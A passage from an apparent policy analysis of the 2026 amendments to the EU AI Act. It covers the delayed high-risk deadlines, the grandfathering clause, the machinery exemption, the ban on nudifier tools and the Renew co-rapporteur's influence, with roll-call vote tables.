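Under that article, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before a cut-off date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and the Act's bans cover both old and new systems. The cut-off in the 2024 text was 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed moving it to the new start dates, extending the window by 16 months for listed uses and two years for products.

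Under the old cut-off, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have to comply once the rules started. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that under the new cut-off such a tool "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its provider alters it substantially. Lagodinsky expected companies to rush systems onto the market for this reason, especially the riskier ones, because those carry the most obligations.

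A recital in the proposal widened the exemption further. Once a provider had sold one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model would be exempt, so the provider could keep selling an old system to new customers. DIGITALEUROPE defended this, arguing that software does not come in separate units and that some products take years to develop and certify. It wanted the rule written into the article itself.

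Lagodinsky's legal reading is right, but his prediction about companies is less certain. The exemption ends when a design changes significantly, so a company that wants to keep the exemption has to limit improvements to its product. How much it has to limit them depends largely on how strictly the authorities interpret "significant". DigitalEurope wants limited updates to fall outside a similar term, "substantial modification".

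McNamara and seven other Renew members tried to keep the original cut-off, and Benifei's amendment would have done the same. The Greens and the Left would have made all older high-risk systems comply by the end of 2030. The compromise that McNamara and Kokalari offered the other groups in March included none of these proposals. Table.Briefings' *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal* (2026) shows that the compromise kept the Commission's wording under the label "grandfathering clause".

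### The missing standards

The main factual premise for the delay, that standards were late, was sound. The adopted omnibus, in the version published by the Council of the EU, lists late standards among its reasons. In February 2026 DigitalEurope expected only a limited number to be ready by the middle of the year, and several not until late 2026 or 2027. DigitalEurope wanted a delay, but its estimate drew on a report from an advisory group within the European standards bodies' AI committee. DigitalEurope attributed the lateness to the Act's novelty and complexity, and said that work could only begin properly once Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act. Once the standards were ready, companies would need at least another 12 months to build them into their products.

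However, McNamara's statement that companies could not reasonably comply is somewhat too strong, because harmonised standards are voluntary. Without them, a company loses the presumption that it complies and has to work out for itself, for example, what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means. That is a serious problem for a small firm without a compliance department, but much less so for a large one.

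The delay rewarded some late preparation. Roccia recalled in *A view from Brussels* that "everyone began working toward that deadline" when it was still clear. Companies that had spent money to meet it gained nothing over those that had waited. The delay also helped the Commission, whose guidance was late, and the member states that had not named their authorities. Companies had not caused the late guidance or the missing authorities, which is a good reason not to make them bear the consequences.

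The Commission's trigger would have made matters worse because slow work on standards could have delayed the rules further, up to the final dates. McNamara and Kokalari rejected it, as PPC Land reported in *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. Fixed dates remove the incentive to delay the standards but do not ensure that they arrive. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, industry can use the same argument to seek another postponement. McNamara's amendment on common specifications was the better safeguard because it gave the Commission a deadline too.

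### When simplification becomes deregulation

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) warned that simplification could upset the fragile balance struck in the original negotiations. Whether a change does so depends largely on what protection remains after an existing duty ends.

The Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. AI in products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, such as cars, the EU first has to write similar requirements into the product law. DigitalEurope wanted to move all the Section A laws into Section B. It argued that manufacturers already have to pass safety checks under product law, and that the bodies that carry out these checks are short of capacity and not always equipped or willing to check AI as well. The Commission had proposed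 such a move for medical devices in December 2025.

Lagodinsky called the idea "very dangerous" because existing product laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Caroli gave the example of a chatbot in a doll that tells a child to do something harmful, and said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU had updated its toy law. McNamara accepted that overlapping rules are difficult for companies, but told Soares that the shift could delay standards in those sectors and amount to deregulation.

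His warning also applied to the package he and Kokalari had put forward three weeks earlier, which moved every law in Section A to Section B and left any gaps to later product legislation. Because it was a compromise offer, it shows how much he was prepared to concede rather than what he preferred. The better objection is that moving the doll out of the Act before the product rules cover AI removes protection, whereas merging the two sets of checks once they do simplifies the law.

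Registration under Article 6(3) is a smaller issue. The Commission's proposal would still have required providers to document why a system was not high-risk and let authorities request the document, but the public would no longer have known that the system existed. DigitalEurope considered registration a burden that did not improve safety. The March package kept the database entry but shortened the form, which addressed most of Renew's November objection at little cost to companies.

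### The missing impact assessment

Before proposing the omnibus, the Commission held a call for evidence, a "reality check" with companies and other interested parties, and a panel of small firms, according to its proposal. Critics thought the process one-sided. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, told Soares of a consultation with 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* accused the Commission of breaching its own rules on preparing laws, and cited an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

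The lack of an impact assessment probably mattered little for the delay itself, because there was already good evidence that standards and national authorities were late. It mattered more for the other changes, because an assessment could have estimated how many systems would stay outside the Act under the later cut-off in Article 111, how many providers rely on the exemption in Article 6(3), and what registration costs them.

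## The 2026 amendments to the Act and the part played by Renew's co-rapporteur

The AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it and six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply. Parliament and the Council changed the proposal considerably before adopting it.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission estimated that its November 2025 proposal, which tied the dates for the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood the AI they worked with. The Commission and member states would have encouraged such training instead. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

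Both results that McNamara emphasised in the plenary debate before the final vote, the ban on tools that make sexual images of real people and the exemption for machinery, were added to the proposal during the negotiations. The proposal's title listed only two laws to be amended, the AI Act and a regulation on aviation safety. The final title adds the Machinery Regulation.

### What a co-rapporteur can decide

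In January 2026, IMCO chose Kokalari as its rapporteur and LIBE chose McNamara. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's amendments, negotiates compromises with the other groups' shadow rapporteurs, and speaks for Parliament in the trilogues. A rapporteur therefore has a lot of influence over what is proposed and how it is worded, but only one vote. The committees adopt the report, the plenary can change it, and both must approve any agreement the negotiators reach with the Council.

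McNamara also had to agree each step with Kokalari, who wanted to simplify the Act more than he did, so their joint texts are weak evidence of what he wanted. The amendments he signed with other Renew members in February, several of which failed, are better evidence.

### From the committee vote to the final law

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. It replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates, added a ban on "nudifier" tools, and eased the Act's duties for products that other EU safety laws already regulate. McNamara told Parliament's press service he was glad that most of Parliament, including "at least the centrist parties", could accept the compromise. The plenary approved the negotiating mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The mandate largely kept the committees' text, and the first trilogue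 was planned for the same day, MLex reported in *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026).

The Council had agreed its own position on 13 March, and it was already close to Parliament's. According to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), both positions set the high-risk dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, restored a simplified form of the registration duty that the Commission wanted to drop, and included a ban on sexual deepfakes.

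The main dispute, over regulated products, delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. Member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, and the two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. Parliament held its final vote on 16 June, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication.

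### How Renew voted in June

Parliament passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The roll call, as compiled in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, divides by group as follows:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
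| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

No Renew member voted against, and nine did not vote. The law would have passed easily without Renew's votes, so the group's influence lay in the drafting.

Three groups on the right, the ECR, the Patriots and ESN, accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Since only 68 members had opposed the March mandate or abstained on it, many of the 135 had almost certainly supported it. The narrower relief for regulated products may explain the change. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller of the ECR said his group would abstain because the law did not simplify the rules enough. The Patriots tried to stop the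 vote with a procedural motion and lost 468 to 135.

Most of Renew's French delegation abstained, Electron Libre reported, for reasons that are unclear. Pisonero Hernández lists Renew among the groups that found the simplification too modest during the debate, but in February Gozi and Yon-Courtin, both elected in France, had opposed any delay. Across all groups, 57 of the 73 French members who voted abstained, including many Socialists. French liberals may therefore have abstained because they found the law too lax, because they found it too strict, or for reasons specific to French politics.

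### The four versions compared

The last column of this table follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal. "Mid-caps" are companies that are too large for the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) but have fewer than 750 employees.

| Subject | Act of 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
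|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other support are confirmed; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Existing systems: February 2027 | Existing systems: 2 November 2026 | Existing systems: 2 December 2026 |
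| "Nudifier" tools | No specific ban | No ban | Ban, except for systems with effective safeguards | Similar ban, also covering child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery and other regulated products | Act applies directly to Section A products, including machinery | No general exemption | Lighter duties for all Section A products | Machinery moves to Section B; Commission may limit overlapping duties for the rest |
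| Smaller firms | Simpler documents and lower fine ceilings for SMEs | Extends this relief to mid-caps | Keeps the extension, with minor changes on fines | Extends it, but with no lower ceiling for mid-caps that breach the bans |
| Sensitive personal data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | Providers and deployers of any AI, where necessary | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary |
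| AI Office | Supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Sole supervisor of most such systems and of AI in very large platforms | Not among the changes Niestadt lists | Sole supervisor, also within one corporate group; powers written into the law |

To find out whether a CV-sorting tool disadvantages a minority, its developer may need to know which applicants belong to that minority, but EU data protection law gives ethnicity special protection. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to those that build or use other AI. All of them may use the sensitive data only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. They may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

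The final law sets out the AI Office's powers over AI systems, which the Commission had wanted to define later in implementing acts. Officials may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give access to its system. They can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool sold by OpenAI and built on its own model, but a national authority would still supervise an independent company's tool built on the same model. Products, critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and banks also stay largely outside the office's exclusive powers, unless the system is part of a very large platform. The law calls for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the funding to be decided in the EU budget.

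### A recruitment tool and a medical device

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants provides a listed high-risk system. The 2024 Act gave it until 2 August 2026 to meet the high-risk requirements, and the final law extended that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

Medical device law normally requires manufacturers to have an outside body check software that looks for tumours on scans, which makes the software high-risk under the AI Act's rules for products. The amendments delay the high-risk requirements for such software by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

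The Commission's trigger could have produced earlier dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules would have covered the recruitment tool from 1 August 2027 and the medical software from 1 February 2028, four and six months earlier than under the final law. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates at the latest the proposal allowed, which tells companies when the rules will start but rules out an earlier start.

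Under the contested Article 111, a recruitment tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, while the same tool launched in January 2028 must comply from its first day. Other rules are not delayed. Since August 2026, for instance, a chatbot that interviews applicants has had to make clear that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

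The medical software may face fewer duties than the 2024 text implied. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission's separate December 2025 proposal on medical devices would go further.

### The ban on nudifier tools

The political push for the ban came at the start of 2026, when changes to Grok, the chatbot on X, let people generate and share sexualised images of adults and children. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ mentioned the outrage this caused when it reported the committee vote in March.

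The final law bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

A provider breaks the law by selling a system made for this purpose. It also breaks the law by failing to take reasonable and adequate preventive measures when people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without significant technical modification. Those measures might include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and correcting misuse that users report. A person or company using a system breaks the law only by making such material with it. The rule on intimate images does not cover cartoons or changes to the background of an existing nude photograph.

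McNamara called this an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for apps built to undress people, but for a general image generator the ban works more like a duty to install good safeguards. A provider that has done so can stay on the market even if someone occasionally gets round them. This distinction is sensible because almost any capable image model could be misused this way, but it leaves regulators to decide case by case which safeguards are adequate. The AI Office will decide for chatbots built into very large platforms, as Grok is on X.

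Several parties share credit for the ban. After the committee vote, McNamara told RTÉ that Parliament's position called for an explicit ban "for the first time". However, the Council had included a ban in its own position five days earlier. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material, which Niestadt does not mention in her summary of the committees' report. The dates do not show who had the idea first, because members and governments had both been working on their texts since January.

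In June McNamara said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". Fergurson and Sochacka (2026) likewise wrote in *Plenary round-up* that the final text upheld Parliament's position. Since both institutions entered the trilogues wanting a ban, any fight between them can only have been about its scope, safeguards or starting date. McNamara helped negotiate those terms and publicly defended the ban more than any other part of the law. The evidence supports calling him one of the ban's main advocates, but does not show that he was its author.

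### The machinery exemption

In the trilogues, Parliament sought lighter duties for every product in Section A of the Act's list, from toys to medical devices, but it obtained an exemption only for machinery.

Under the 2024 Act, the manufacturer of a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes too close would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now it follows the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add requirements on AI. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and give a consistent level of protection. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

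This arrangement largely resolves the objection that moving a product out of the Act leaves a gap in protection. The remaining weakness is the deadline. If the Commission is late, as it was with guidance on the high-risk rules, no provision would bring machinery back under the Act in the meantime.

Manufacturers of other products received smaller concessions. AI that only assists users, saves energy or improves convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people. For example, the high-risk rules would cover a system that controls a lift's brakes, but normally not one that tunes its electricity use. The change met a demand Kokalari had made in March, when she said companies needed to know whether they were high-risk.

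In the European Parliament's June announcement of the vote, the two co-rapporteurs described the law differently. Kokalari said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and welcomed the end of duplicate rules for machinery. McNamara spoke of preserving the Act's architecture and of "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards".

His description fits the text. The result was also closer to his stated view than the mandate he was defending was, since he had earlier warned that a broad shift to product law could amount to deregulation. But the Council's resistance is a likelier reason than his influence for Parliament getting so much less than it asked for, as the Council had largely kept the Commission's proposal, which contained no such shift. The trilogues were closed, so it is impossible to tell how hard McNamara argued for a mandate he had reservations about.

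### McNamara's other gains and losses

The law includes several changes that McNamara or Renew had wanted, though most had wide support. McNamara and Kokalari rejected the Commission's trigger, but so did the Council, and the trade association CCIA Europe had proposed the dates that Parliament adopted.

Registration was the only specific request on the AI Act in Renew's letter of November 2025, so it is the best test of the group's own influence. The law still requires providers to register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Data protection authorities, civil society groups and the EU's Economic and Social Committee had also objected to dropping public registration or leaving the classification purely internal, and the Council restored the duty before Parliament voted. Registration still leaves the "public trace" that Renew asked for, but providers no longer have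 to publish a summary of why their system is not high-risk, so the public has less to scrutinise.

Parliament had a clearer effect on two less prominent points. The Commission wanted to give existing systems six extra months to start marking AI-generated content, Parliament proposed three, and they settled on four. Companies must also once again take measures to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Parliament's March text contained a similar duty, and Niestadt lists no such change in the Council's text. As co-rapporteur, McNamara can claim some of the credit for both, together with Kokalari and the shadow rapporteurs.

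Renew's co-rapporteur did not get the earlier dates he proposed in his February amendments, as the law uses the Commission's final dates for the delay. He also failed to keep the original cut-off for systems already on sale. A non-binding recital replaced his deadline for the Commission to write common specifications. It says that the Commission should have the necessary support ready "in due time".
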